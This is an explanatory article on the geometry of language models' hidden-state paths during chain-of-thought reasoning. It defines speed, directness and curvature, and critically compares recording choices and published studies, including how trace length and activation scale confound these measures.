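# The geometry of hidden-state paths during chain-of-thought reasoning

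## What a hidden-state path is and what researchers hope to learn from it

A hidden-state path is the ordered series of internal vectors that a language model produces as it writes a text. Researchers are mostly interested in the paths produced during chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models write out before they answer a question. They treat the vectors as points in a space of several thousand dimensions and measure how long the path through them is, how sharply it bends, and how far its end lies from its start. They hope to use the path's shape to learn something about the reasoning that the written words leave out.

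### How a model writes

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which then stay fixed. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

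Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At the bottom of the stack the model turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and each layer then adds something to it. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, write the step as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the update that the layer computes. Part of the update comes from attention, an operation that brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the token to come.

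A hidden state is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 3,584 numbers. Individual numbers are seldom interpretable, so researchers work with distances and directions instead. To get a path, they choose one layer and record its vector for each token as the model writes, so a text of 500 tokens gives a path of 500 points.

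Researchers draw a hidden-state path by connecting the states a model computes at successive tokens. For each new token, the model starts with that token's own vector and updates it layer by layer, using information from earlier tokens, rather than moving the previous hidden state a little further along. The word "path" is therefore partly misleading, because it suggests one thing travelling through space. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found almost no tendency for one step to continue in the direction of the step before.

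But the states depend on one another, because every token feeds into all the later ones. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced only the first token in the opening stretch of an existing piece of reasoning, then had the model continue from there. How long the model continued depended on the replacement token.

### A short trace

Take an invented example. Someone asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19, and the model writes this before giving its answer:

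> Pair the ends: 1 + 19 = 20, 3 + 17 = 20, and so on. There are 9 odd numbers, so that makes 4.5 pairs, and 4.5 × 20 = 90. Wait, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 is ten numbers, not nine. So 5 pairs, and 5 × 20 = 100. Check: the first n odd numbers add up to n², and 10² = 100.

This text is the trace. It can be divided into phases, each with one function. The model tries a method, calculates, corrects the calculation and verifies the result. "Wait" is a reflection token, a word that often begins a reconsideration. The model then backtracks mildly, discarding the figure of 90 and returning to the count of numbers but keeping the idea of pairing. It would have backtracked further if it had dropped the pairs and added the numbers one by one.

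Whether a sentence corrects a specific error or abandons an approach is a matter of judgement. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, had three language models label every sentence of many reasoning traces, with a separate label for each of these cases. The models' labels differed most often over which of the two applied.

Each token in the trace corresponds to a point on the hidden-state path. The path may jump at "Wait", or turn back afterwards towards the region it occupied while the model was counting. It may also do nothing unusual there, in which case "Wait" is a habit of phrasing and the correction came from somewhere else. Researchers can't tell from the text alone which of these happened.

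### Across tokens or across layers

The hidden states from one trace form a grid, with a column for every token and a row for every layer. Each row is a token path, $h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_T$ at a fixed layer. Each column is a layer path, which follows a single token from the first layer to the last. Researchers call both "trajectories", often without saying which they mean, and some combine them. Damirchi and colleagues, for instance, join the layer-to-layer changes of every token into one long sequence.

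In a given model, every layer path has the same number of points because the number of layers is fixed. A token path grows with the text, so trace length alone affects almost any measurement of it. The token path is still the natural one to study in chain-of-thought work, because the reasoning proceeds token by token. "Path" without qualification means the token path.

### Four tools

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. If it works on traces it was not trained on, the states hold information about that property in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Damirchi and colleagues warn that a probe may have learned to detect particular words instead of the property.

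In steering, researchers alter a model's hidden states while it generates text, usually by adding a vector $d$ at some layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If this changes the model's behaviour in a way that a random vector of the same size does not, researchers have reason to think the direction of $d$ matters.

Nobody can directly visualize a path through 3,584 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of states varies most, and plotting the states along only the top two or three gives a picture of the path. The picture omits all other variation, so two stretches of the path that touch in the plot may be far apart in the full space.

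AUROC measures how well a score separates correct traces from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a random correct trace scores higher than a random incorrect one. For example, three correct traces and two incorrect ones form six pairs. If the correct trace scores higher in five of those pairs, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, regardless of how many traces are correct.

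### Why reasoning models invite this

A reasoning model is trained to write a long trace before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-documented early case. The researchers had an existing model write 16 responses to each training question. They rewarded responses for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between a pair of tags, then adjusted the weights to favour responses that scored above the group's average. They did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

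During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model interrupted its work with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then went back to the original equation and squared both sides again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists both "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of such reconsideration.

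Traces have since become longer. In *TRACE* (2026), the mean length ranged from about 500 tokens for one open model to about 5,200 for another, on somewhat different sets of questions. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) asked three newer models, at their highest effort setting, to prove that pairs of short programs always give the same output. The median response was between 60,800 and 114,000 tokens long, depending on the model, and five of the 600 attempts succeeded.

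That result shows why a trace's length is a poor guide to the process that produced it. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that a model that writes more on a hard question may be running the same process for longer or doing something different inside, and counting tokens doesn't reveal which. They therefore compare each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned baseline, a similar model trained to follow instructions but not to write long traces. Long traces are useful for studying paths because they provide many points, visible events such as "Wait" at known positions, and often a final answer that a program can mark right or wrong.

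### Where the idea came from

The geometric approach is older than reasoning models. Vision scientists had proposed that the brain straightens the path of its internal states as it processes a sequence of images, which would make the next state easier to extrapolate. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested the same idea on language. They ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through a version of GPT-2 and measured the average angle between consecutive word-to-word steps in each layer.

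The paths bent less in the middle layers than in the early ones. An untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern, and the paths straightened more in larger models. Gjølbye and colleagues later classified this as a study of layer paths, which is not quite right because it measured a token path at each layer and compared them. The published figures are reductions from the first layer's curvature, so a path that is straighter than it was in the first layer can still zigzag.

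Later studies support the finding. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found the same rise and fall in straightness in Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model, with a weaker effect for random text. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar in brain scans of people listening to speech. But these results concern the processing of ordinary language and don't show what a path looks like over thousands of tokens of mathematics.

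Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) linked layer paths to correctness in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, which aimed to judge a model's answers without labeled examples to learn from. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer at each layer, which gave one point per layer, and measured the distance and angle between these points from layer to layer. Correct answers tended to follow a more roundabout path.

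A score built from the two measures reached an average AUROC of 0.75 on mathematics across seven models, compared with 0.66 for the best existing method. It reached only 0.64 or 0.65 on the other three types of question, and a simpler version of the score did worse than guessing on mathematics for one of the seven models.

Averaging over tokens discards their order. In the invented trace above, the wrong total, the "Wait" and the check would all be combined into one point per layer. Studies of token paths keep the order, and can reach conclusions that seem to be the opposite. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) found that incorrect responses wandered more, while correct ones ended further from where they began. The two studies don't contradict each other because they measured different things, so a claim that correct reasoning takes a "direct" or "winding" path means little unless it specifies which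 path.

### Three questions

Researchers want to know whether the path shows what the model is doing. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found that the hidden states just before each numbered step of a solution occupy separate regions, so a linear probe can usually tell which step comes next. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) goes further, treating displacement as progress and curvature as a sign of instability. Those readings are hypotheses. The path may instead mostly follow the wording, since a stretch full of digits will sit apart from a stretch of prose whether or not the model is "calculating" in any deeper sense.

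Researchers hope to learn whether the path differs when reasoning fails. In one encouraging result, Sun and colleagues used the last steps of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. However, hard questions produce both longer traces and more mistakes, so a measure that only tracks length or difficulty can appear to detect bad reasoning.

Researchers also want to know whether changing the path changes the outcome. Paths could differ reliably between good and bad reasoning and still be only a by-product of whatever makes the reasoning good or bad. Steering is the obvious test, since it alters the hidden states directly and leaves the question given to the model unchanged.

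Recording hidden-state paths requires access to a model's weights. People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface receive only text. Gjølbye and colleagues used answers from 32 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate how hard the study's questions were, but could record paths from only 11, all open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion weights. Even for these models, saving the states slowed generation considerably, the work took weeks to months, and the results fill about three terabytes. Sun and colleagues studied three versions of one 8-billion-weight model. Developers of closed models can record their own systems, but the public evidence comes mostly from small and medium open models, many of them a generation or more behind the systems that now write traces of 100,000 tokens.

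## Recording a path and computing its speed, directness and curvature

Researchers recording a path must decide which part of the text counts as the trace, which layer to record, how often to record it, and which coordinates to measure distances in. The main studies made these choices differently, so "speed" or "curvature" often refers to different quantities in different papers. Most of the differences between studies come from these choices rather than from the formulas, which are short.

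### Where the trace begins and ends

*Tracing the Traces* uses only the tokens between the tags that enclose a reasoning model's trace, excluding the question and the final answer. Instruction-tuned baselines don't write these tags, so researchers have to guess where the reasoning stops.

Gjølbye and colleagues ended a baseline's trace at the first sign of an answer. This was the start of a code block in programming problems, a boxed expression in mathematics, and the word "SATISFIABLE" or "UNSATISFIABLE" in logic puzzles, which ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. If they found no such sign, they used the whole output.

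This rule keeps the answer out of the path but can cut a baseline model's path short. On programming problems, the cut typically came 97% of the way through the output for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, but only 38% of the way through for its baseline, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The baseline starts writing code early, so its path omits anything it works out while writing the code. When Gjølbye and colleagues used whole outputs instead, the correlation between directness and question difficulty changed by an average of 0.009 for reasoning models and 0.090 for baselines. The largest change for a baseline was 0.221, large enough to affect a close comparison.

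Limits on output length also affect the data. TRACED, the method introduced in *Beyond Scalars* (unrelated to the *TRACE* study), limits instruction-tuned models to 4,096 tokens and reasoning models to 16,384. It then discards every trace without an end marker, including those cut off by the limit, so the longest attempts are missing from the results. Gjølbye and colleagues set the limit at 32,768 tokens.

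### Which layer

Gjølbye and colleagues recorded five evenly spaced layers (the 1st, 7th, 14th, 21st and 28th in a 28-layer model). They computed every measure separately for each layer and reported the median. *Tracing the Traces* recorded all the layers and averaged the results. When activations are larger in some layers, often the later ones, an average of raw distances mostly reflects those layers.

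TRACED uses only the final layer. Sun and colleagues recorded every layer but measured distances between steps at the final one, arguing that it reflects all the earlier processing and generally separates the steps most clearly. The model converts this layer's states directly into probabilities for the next token, so they are closely tied to that token. Information the model will use much later may be easier to detect in earlier layers.

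The choice of layer can change a result's sign. Gjølbye and colleagues correlated directness with difficulty on logic puzzles, adjusting for trace length. For a typical reasoning model, the correlation ranged from −0.30 to +0.49 across layers. On programming problems it ranged from +0.26 to +0.48, so the layer mattered much less.

### Which points

TRACED records a state at every token. This keeps all the detail, including exactly where a word such as "Wait" appears, but much of it concerns wording. Each state starts from its own token's vector, so in a line such as "3 + 17 = 20", where numbers and symbols alternate, the states are likely to jump back and forth even though the model is only adding two numbers. The speed from one token to the next therefore partly measures how different the two tokens are.

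Gjølbye and colleagues recorded hidden states only at every tenth token. For a 10,000-token trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recorded at five layers, this reduces the data from about 179 million numbers to about 18 million. But the recording misses the token "Wait" itself nine times out of ten, though later states may still show its influence. Sampling also doesn't remove the effect of wording, because each recorded state still belongs to a single token, which may be a digit in one sample and a comma in the next.

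*Tracing the Traces* divides each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and averages the states in each block. The stated purpose is to smooth out token-level fluctuations and keep the large-scale movement. If the fluctuations were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about 22 (the square root of 500). Fluctuations in neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real reduction is smaller, but averaging should still remove much of the noise.

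Averaging hidden states over 500-token windows hides brief changes. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and returns to its earlier approach within one window, the path shows only a single averaged point. Short traces also give too few points to form a useful path. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives ten points, but a trace of 500 gives only one, so there is no movement to measure.

Sun and colleagues chose points by their function in the text. They told the model to begin each step of its solution with the word "Step" and recorded the hidden state only at the token just before each of those markers and before the final-answer marker, so the path omits the states within each step. At these positions the model has finished one step and not yet started another, which makes the points comparable across solutions. The token itself also varies little, since it is likely to be a line break or punctuation.

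The first recorded state is taken at the token before "Step 1", before any of the solution is written, so it mostly reflects the question. In correct solutions of grade-school mathematics problems by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average distance was 170 from the first recorded state to the second, and 80 between the last two steps. Part of this difference may come from the change from reading the question to writing the solution, rather than from the model slowing down as it nears the answer.

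Requiring a layout also affects the states. When Sun and colleagues gave the same model only a minimal instruction to think step by step, it still wrote "Step" headings in 64.5% of its responses. In the rest it used paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or a single block of text, and the researchers recorded states at the natural breaks. The average cosine similarity between these states and the states recorded under the required layout was about 0.41, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

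### The public archive

Gjølbye and colleagues have published their three terabytes of recordings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The archive pairs the text of each trace with its sampled states, indexed by problem, model, run, layer and token position. It covers six reasoning models and five baselines, because two of the reasoning models share a baseline. The study was designed to have each of these 11 models attempt 1,500 problems five times each, which gives 82,500 traces, not counting extra runs of one model.

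Anyone can now compute a new measure on these paths without running a model, or check whether earlier results hold under a different formula. But the archive holds only every tenth token at five layers, so studying the three tokens after "Wait" requires a new recording.

### Which coordinates

The simplest option is to use the hidden state's raw values, as Gjølbye and colleagues and *Tracing the Traces* do. But a few coordinates often vary far more than the rest and dominate every distance, as *Beyond Scalars* points out. If one of 3,584 coordinates changes by 50 between two tokens and each of the others changes by 0.5, that one coordinate accounts for 74% of the squared distance, whether or not it affects what the model writes.

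Principal components are the raw coordinates rotated to line up with the directions of greatest variation, and a rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged. The geometry changes only when researchers drop some of the components, as Sun and colleagues did when they kept 128 of them to predict whether answers were correct. Researchers can choose the components that vary most without knowing which traces succeeded, but this keeps large variations even if they are irrelevant and may discard small ones that matter.

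TRACED builds its coordinates in two stages. The first weights each state by its effect on the output vocabulary. A model gets its next-token probabilities by multiplying its final state by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converting the resulting scores. TRACED defines the length of a step $v$ as the size of the change it makes to the scores:

$$\|v\|_G = \sqrt{v^\top G v} = \|W_U v\|, \qquad G = W_U^\top W_U.$$

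For example, suppose a state has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens. The first token's score is 3 times the first coordinate, and the second token's score is 0.1 times the second coordinate. A step of 1 along the first coordinate then has length 3, and a step of 1 along the second has length 0.1, so a coordinate that barely affects the output adds little to the length.

A path measured this way can move even when the probabilities stay the same, contrary to the claim in *Beyond Scalars* that any such movement reflects a shift in them. Probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so raising every score by the same amount changes none of them but still counts as a step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising every score by 0.1 gives a step of length about 32. The weighting also ties the path more closely to the next word, which is an odd choice for studying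 anything beyond the wording. A change that affects only what the model will write a hundred tokens later could have almost no length.

In the second stage, TRACED keeps just eight directions in the weighted space. It chooses them using traces already labelled correct or incorrect:

1. For each trace, it takes the steps between adjacent tokens and computes a matrix $C_n$ that describes how large those steps are in every direction.
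2. It averages these matrices over the correct traces to get $C^+$ and over the incorrect traces to get $C^-$.
3. It computes $S = C^+ - \lambda C^-$, where $\lambda$ scales the second matrix to the same overall size as the first.
4. It keeps the eight directions in which $S$ is largest (its top eight eigenvectors).

A hidden state $h_t$ becomes $z_t = B^\top G^{1/2} h_t$, where the columns of $B$ are the eight directions. The subtraction is meant to cancel movement common to all text, such as movement due to grammar.

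This step makes the measure supervised, meaning that it depends on examples with known answers. Suppose correct traces have an average squared step of 4 along the x-axis and 3 along the y-axis, and incorrect traces have 3 and 4. Subtracting the incorrect values from the correct ones gives +1 for x and −1 for y, so a method that keeps only one direction keeps x. It would find that correct traces "move more", which would not hold for the path as a whole because they move less along y and the two groups have the same total.

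TRACED keeps all attempts at a question on the same side of the split between calibration and testing, so its test scores are a fair measure of how well it classifies traces from new questions. But the scores can't establish that a path shows the same pattern before anyone has looked at the answers. An experiment that removed the eight directions is more informative on that point. In the four cases tested, removing them lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a score separates one group from another, by 0.015 to 0.037. Most of the performance therefore doesn't depend on choosing those directions, although even the reduced version uses labelled traces to learn what displacement and curvature to expect from each group.

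### The basic measures

Let $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_T$ be the recorded states, in whatever coordinates the researchers have chosen. Double bars stand for the ordinary straight-line length of a vector. The speed at step $t$ is the distance from the previous state:

$$s_t = \|h_t - h_{t-1}\|.$$

No clock is involved. The unit of time is the gap between recorded points, which may be one token, ten tokens, a block of 500 or a whole step of a solution. Adding up the speeds gives the path length, and the distance between the two ends gives the net displacement:

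$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad \Delta = \|h_T - h_0\|.$$

Directness is their ratio, $D = \Delta / L$. It equals 1 if the path runs in a straight line without turning back, and 0 if the path ends where it started. Gjølbye and colleagues use it as their main measure but warn that longer traces have lower directness for purely mechanical reasons.

*Tracing the Traces* uses similar measures. Its "cumulative change" is path length, and its "net change" is net displacement divided by the number of blocks. Its "aligned change" is the average cosine of the angle between each step and the line from the first state to the last. Directness averages the same cosines but gives longer steps more weight, so the two measures are identical at any layer where all the steps are equally long.

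Bending needs at least three points. Write $u = h_t - h_{t-1}$ for the step into a point and $v = h_{t+1} - h_t$ for the step out of it. The turning angle is

$$\theta_t = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right),$$

which is 0 degrees if the path carries straight on and 180 if it reverses.

Random data gives a baseline for the turning angle. If each step goes in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, consecutive steps are almost at right angles, so the turning angle is close to 90 degrees. If the positions are independent random points around a fixed centre, the angle is about 120 degrees. A step towards an outlying point is usually followed by a step back towards the centre, because most points lie nearer the centre. An average of 120 degrees therefore does not by itself show that the model keeps reversing its reasoning, since positions with no order produce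 the same angle.

Turning angle ignores the lengths of the steps. Menger curvature, named after the mathematician Karl Menger, takes them into account. Three points that don't lie on one line determine a circle, and the curvature is 1 divided by that circle's radius:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{4 \times \text{area of the triangle}}{\text{product of its three sides}} = \frac{2\sin\theta_t}{\|h_{t+1} - h_{t-1}\|}.$$

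A tight bend fits a small circle, so its curvature is high. Gjølbye and colleagues mostly report the standard deviation of curvature along a path, which measures how much the curvature varies rather than how much the path bends. A path that went steadily round a small circle would have high curvature but a standard deviation of zero.

TRACED borrows its formula from the physics of moving objects. Velocity is the current step, $v_t$, and acceleration is the change from this step to the next, $a_t = v_{t+1} - v_t$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

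$$\kappa_t = \frac{\sqrt{\|v_t\|^2\|a_t\|^2 - (v_t \cdot a_t)^2}}{\|v_t\|^3} = \frac{\|v_{t+1}\|\sin\theta_t}{\|v_t\|^2}.$$

The second form follows from the first by simple algebra and makes the formula's behaviour easier to see. TRACED averages this curvature over the path and also uses the net displacement divided by the number of tokens.

### A path with three points

For example, the path (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) goes one unit right and then one unit up, so its length is 2. The straight line from start to end has length √2, or 1.41, so the directness is 1.41/2, or 0.71. The path turns through 90 degrees. The three points form a triangle with area 0.5 and sides of 1, 1 and 1.41, so the Menger curvature is (4 × 0.5)/(1 × 1 × 1.41), or 1.41. TRACED's formula gives a curvature of 1, because both steps have length 1 and the sine of 90 degrees is 1.

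Now double every coordinate, so that the path runs (0,0), (2,0), (2,2).

| Measure | Original path | Doubled path |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 2 | 4 |
| Net displacement | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Directness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Turning angle | 90° | 90° |
| Menger curvature | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| TRACED's curvature | 1 | 0.5 |

The shape hasn't changed, but both curvatures have halved, because the same bend now fits a circle twice as large. If one model's activations are twice as large as another's, its paths will appear to bend half as much, so raw curvature can't be used to compare two models, or two layers of one model. Turning angle and directness don't depend on scale, and neither does curvature multiplied by the average speed, which is 1.41 for both paths in the example. Gjølbye and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating correlations within each model and layer, where the scale cancels out.

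*Beyond Scalars* describes its curvature as scale-invariant, but the table shows that it changes with scale. The confusion probably comes from the paper's theoretical appendix, where the proofs use a different quantity, $1 - \cos\theta$, which is scale-invariant. The experiments use the formula with velocity and acceleration, which gives lower curvature when steps are larger. TRACED's coordinates favour directions in which correct traces take relatively large steps, so some of the low curvature that TRACED finds in correct traces could come from the choice of coordinates.

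The formula also depends heavily on which step comes first. If a step of 0.1 is followed by a step of 1 at a right angle, the curvature is 100. Reversing the path gives 0.1, a thousand times smaller, while the Menger curvature is about 2 in both directions. A few very short steps can therefore dominate the average over a whole trace. And because the formula uses the sine of the turning angle, steps of equal length that turn by 30 degrees and by 150 degrees get the same curvature, even though the first is a slight change of course and the second is nearly a reversal.

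Menger curvature has a milder form of this problem. The path (0,0), (1,0), (0.5,0) goes forward and comes halfway back, but its three points lie on a line, so its curvature is zero, just like that of a path that never turned. Only the turning angle, which is 180 degrees, shows the reversal. An exact reversal is extremely unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but reporting turning angles alongside curvature would still help anyone looking for signs of backtracking.

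The example also shows the effect of recording fewer points. Without the middle point, the path is a straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) with a length of 1.41, a directness of 1 and no bend to measure. Skipping points never lengthens a path, because a straight line is never longer than a detour. If the endpoints stay the same, recording a trace at every tenth token therefore gives a directness at least as high as recording it at every token, and usually higher. Values from studies with different recording intervals can't be compared.

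### Does the shape follow the logic or the subject?

Researchers can use these measures to test whether a path's shape reflects an argument's structure or only its subject. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Reasoning* by putting the same arguments into different words. They proposed that topic and language largely determine where a path lies, while logic determines how it moves.

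GPT-5 wrote 30 logical skeletons, each a sequence of 8 to 16 symbolic steps. One starts with "A implies B" and "B implies C", later adds A as a fact, and then derives B and C. GPT-5 then rewrote each skeleton for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, keeping the number and order of the steps. In its weather version, converging moisture brings thunderclouds, which bring heavy rain. In its finance version, a company that earns enough to cover its interest payments can meet its obligations, so the bank approves a loan. The full set has 2,430 sequences, which would fit 2,400 versions in words plus the 30 symbolic originals.

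Zhou and colleagues fed these texts to six models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They averaged the final layer's states over the tokens of each step, so a text with nine steps became a path of nine points. They then compared paths in three ways. Position similarity is the average cosine similarity between the paths' states, and velocity similarity is the average cosine similarity between the changes from one state to the next. For curvature, they computed the Menger curvature along each path and correlated the resulting series. They averaged each kind of similarity over pairs of texts with the same logic, the same topic or the same language.

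| Similarity of | Texts share | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Qwen2 0.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Logic | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Position | Topic | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Position | Language | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Velocity | Logic | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
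| Velocity | Topic | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Velocity | Language | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | Logic | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | Topic | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Curvature | Language | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Position depends mostly on language. Texts in the same language have similarities of 0.74 to 0.89, while texts on the same topic score only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than texts with the same logic. The topic's share is small, although Zhou and colleagues describe position as dominated by topic and language together.

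The order changes for velocity and curvature. Texts with the same logic have the most similar steps, although their cosine of 0.17 means that corresponding steps are still about 80 degrees apart. The result is much stronger for curvature. The paths of two texts with the same logical skeleton tend to bend sharply at the same steps, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for texts that share a topic or a language. This pattern is very stable across the six models. Correlation ignores the overall size of the curvatures, so differences in activation scale don't affect the comparison.

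Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have internalised logic beyond the surface of the text, and present this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view that language models recombine patterns of words without understanding them. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the versions of a skeleton share textual form as well as logic. If the first step is a conditional, it is an "If ... then" sentence in weather, finance and every other topic. Step 6 of the published example cites steps 1 and 5 by the same bracketed numbers in both topics, and in both English and German. A path could bend at step 6 because the text switches there from stating facts to citing earlier lines, and a model could track that switch without following the argument.

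The shuffled texts in the last column don't show whether the similarity comes from shared logic or shared sentence forms. Putting the steps in random order lowers velocity and curvature similarity to between 0.02 and 0.04, so the order of the steps matters. But if each text has its own random order, shuffling misaligns both the sentence forms and the logic, and either could explain the drop. A better control would keep the sentence forms and the bracketed numbers but make the conclusions invalid. Another would express one skeleton in deliberately varied phrasing. The paper also gives no rule for comparing skeletons with different numbers of steps, whereas versions of one skeleton always line up exactly.

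The paper's use of the terms "flows" and "velocities" assumes that the states are samples from a smooth curve, and an appendix constructs such a curve. But a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite series of distinct points, so the assumption justifies these terms without providing any information about models. Zhou and colleagues accept that no experiment could verify the assumption, because text comes in separate tokens.

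The recorded models in this experiment read text written by GPT-5. For any given text, the path is the same whether a model reads it or writes it. A transformer's state at a token depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a model that rereads its own trace after the same question computes the same states as when it wrote the trace, apart from rounding. Researchers can therefore generate traces first and record the paths afterwards.

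The kind of text is different. GPT-5's sequences are short and orderly, and its instructions required coherent steps. The sequences contain no "Wait", no abandoned attempts and no wrong totals that are later corrected. A small model might never have written them itself. Zhou and colleagues say that they study understanding, not generation, and therefore can't relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers. Their result concerns how paths bend when a model reads a tidy argument, and it doesn't establish whether paths bend the same way when a model works through a problem.

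## Removing the effect of trace length

Directness falls as a path gets longer, even if the pattern of movement stays the same, so a raw comparison of hard and easy questions partly reflects differences in trace length. Researchers need to know how length alone affects a measure before they can attribute differences in it to anything else.

### Why a longer path looks less direct

Take a path of $T$ steps, $u_1, \ldots, u_T$, each of length $s$ and each in a random direction independent of the others. This is a random walk. Its path length is $Ts$. Its net displacement is the length of the sum of the steps, and squaring that gives

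$$\Delta^2 = \|u_1 + \cdots + u_T\|^2 = \sum_{t} \|u_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j.$$

The first sum equals $Ts^2$. The dot products in the second sum are positive as often as negative and average zero, so the typical net displacement is $s\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by the path length gives

$$D \approx \frac{s\sqrt{T}}{Ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

A walk of 100 steps therefore has a directness of about 0.10, and a walk of 400 steps about 0.05. Almost every walk in 3,584 dimensions comes within 2 or 3% of these values, because random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. In two dimensions, individual walks would vary widely.

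Now suppose each state is an independent random point around a fixed centre, so the path has no drift. In many dimensions, any two such points are about the same distance $r$ apart, so each step has length of about $r$, as does the straight line from the first state to the last. The path length is then about $Tr$, and the directness is about $r/(Tr) = 1/T$.

| Path | Directness, 100 steps | Directness, 400 steps | Directness × √T, 100 steps | Directness × √T, 400 steps |
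|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Points around a fixed centre | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Real hidden states probably behave like a mixture of scatter around a centre and a random walk. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that hidden-state paths fluctuate strongly from token to token, and concluded that a single token's state mostly holds information local to that token. That resembles scatter around a centre, but the centre may drift as the reasoning proceeds. If the scatter gives steps of length 10 and the centre takes random steps of length 1, directness is about 0.014 after 100 steps and 0.0056 after 400. Quadrupling the length therefore divides directness by 2.5, compared with 2 for a pure random walk and 4 for pure scatter. No single power of $T$ corrects such a path at every length.

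Biologists met this problem when they tracked immune cells through tissue, where they call directness the confinement ratio. Textor, Sinn and de Boer (2013), in *Analytical results on the Beauchemin model of lymphocyte migration*, worked out the square of this ratio for a simulated cell that runs straight for a fixed time and then picks a new random direction. The squared ratio falls towards zero as the observation gets longer, but multiplying it by time gives a value that settles at a constant. That constant is proportional to how long the cell runs before turning, which is a property of the movement itself. Textor and colleagues credit Beltman and colleagues with the idea of multiplying the ratio by the square root of time. Pizzagalli, Pulfer and colleagues (2022), in *In Vivo Motility Patterns Displayed by Immune Cells Under Inflammatory Conditions*, advise either comparing the ratio only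 between tracks of similar duration or normalising it.

### Why dividing by the number of steps doesn't help

A tempting correction is to divide net displacement by $T$. But path length is $T$ times the average speed $\bar{s}$, so

$$\frac{\Delta}{T} = D \times \bar{s}.$$

The "corrected" measure equals directness multiplied by average speed, so at constant speed it falls with trace length exactly as directness does. Dividing net displacement by $T$ would remove the effect of length for a path that drifts steadily in one direction, because its net displacement grows in proportion to $T$. In a random walk, net displacement grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so dividing by $T$ overcorrects and gives shorter traces higher scores.

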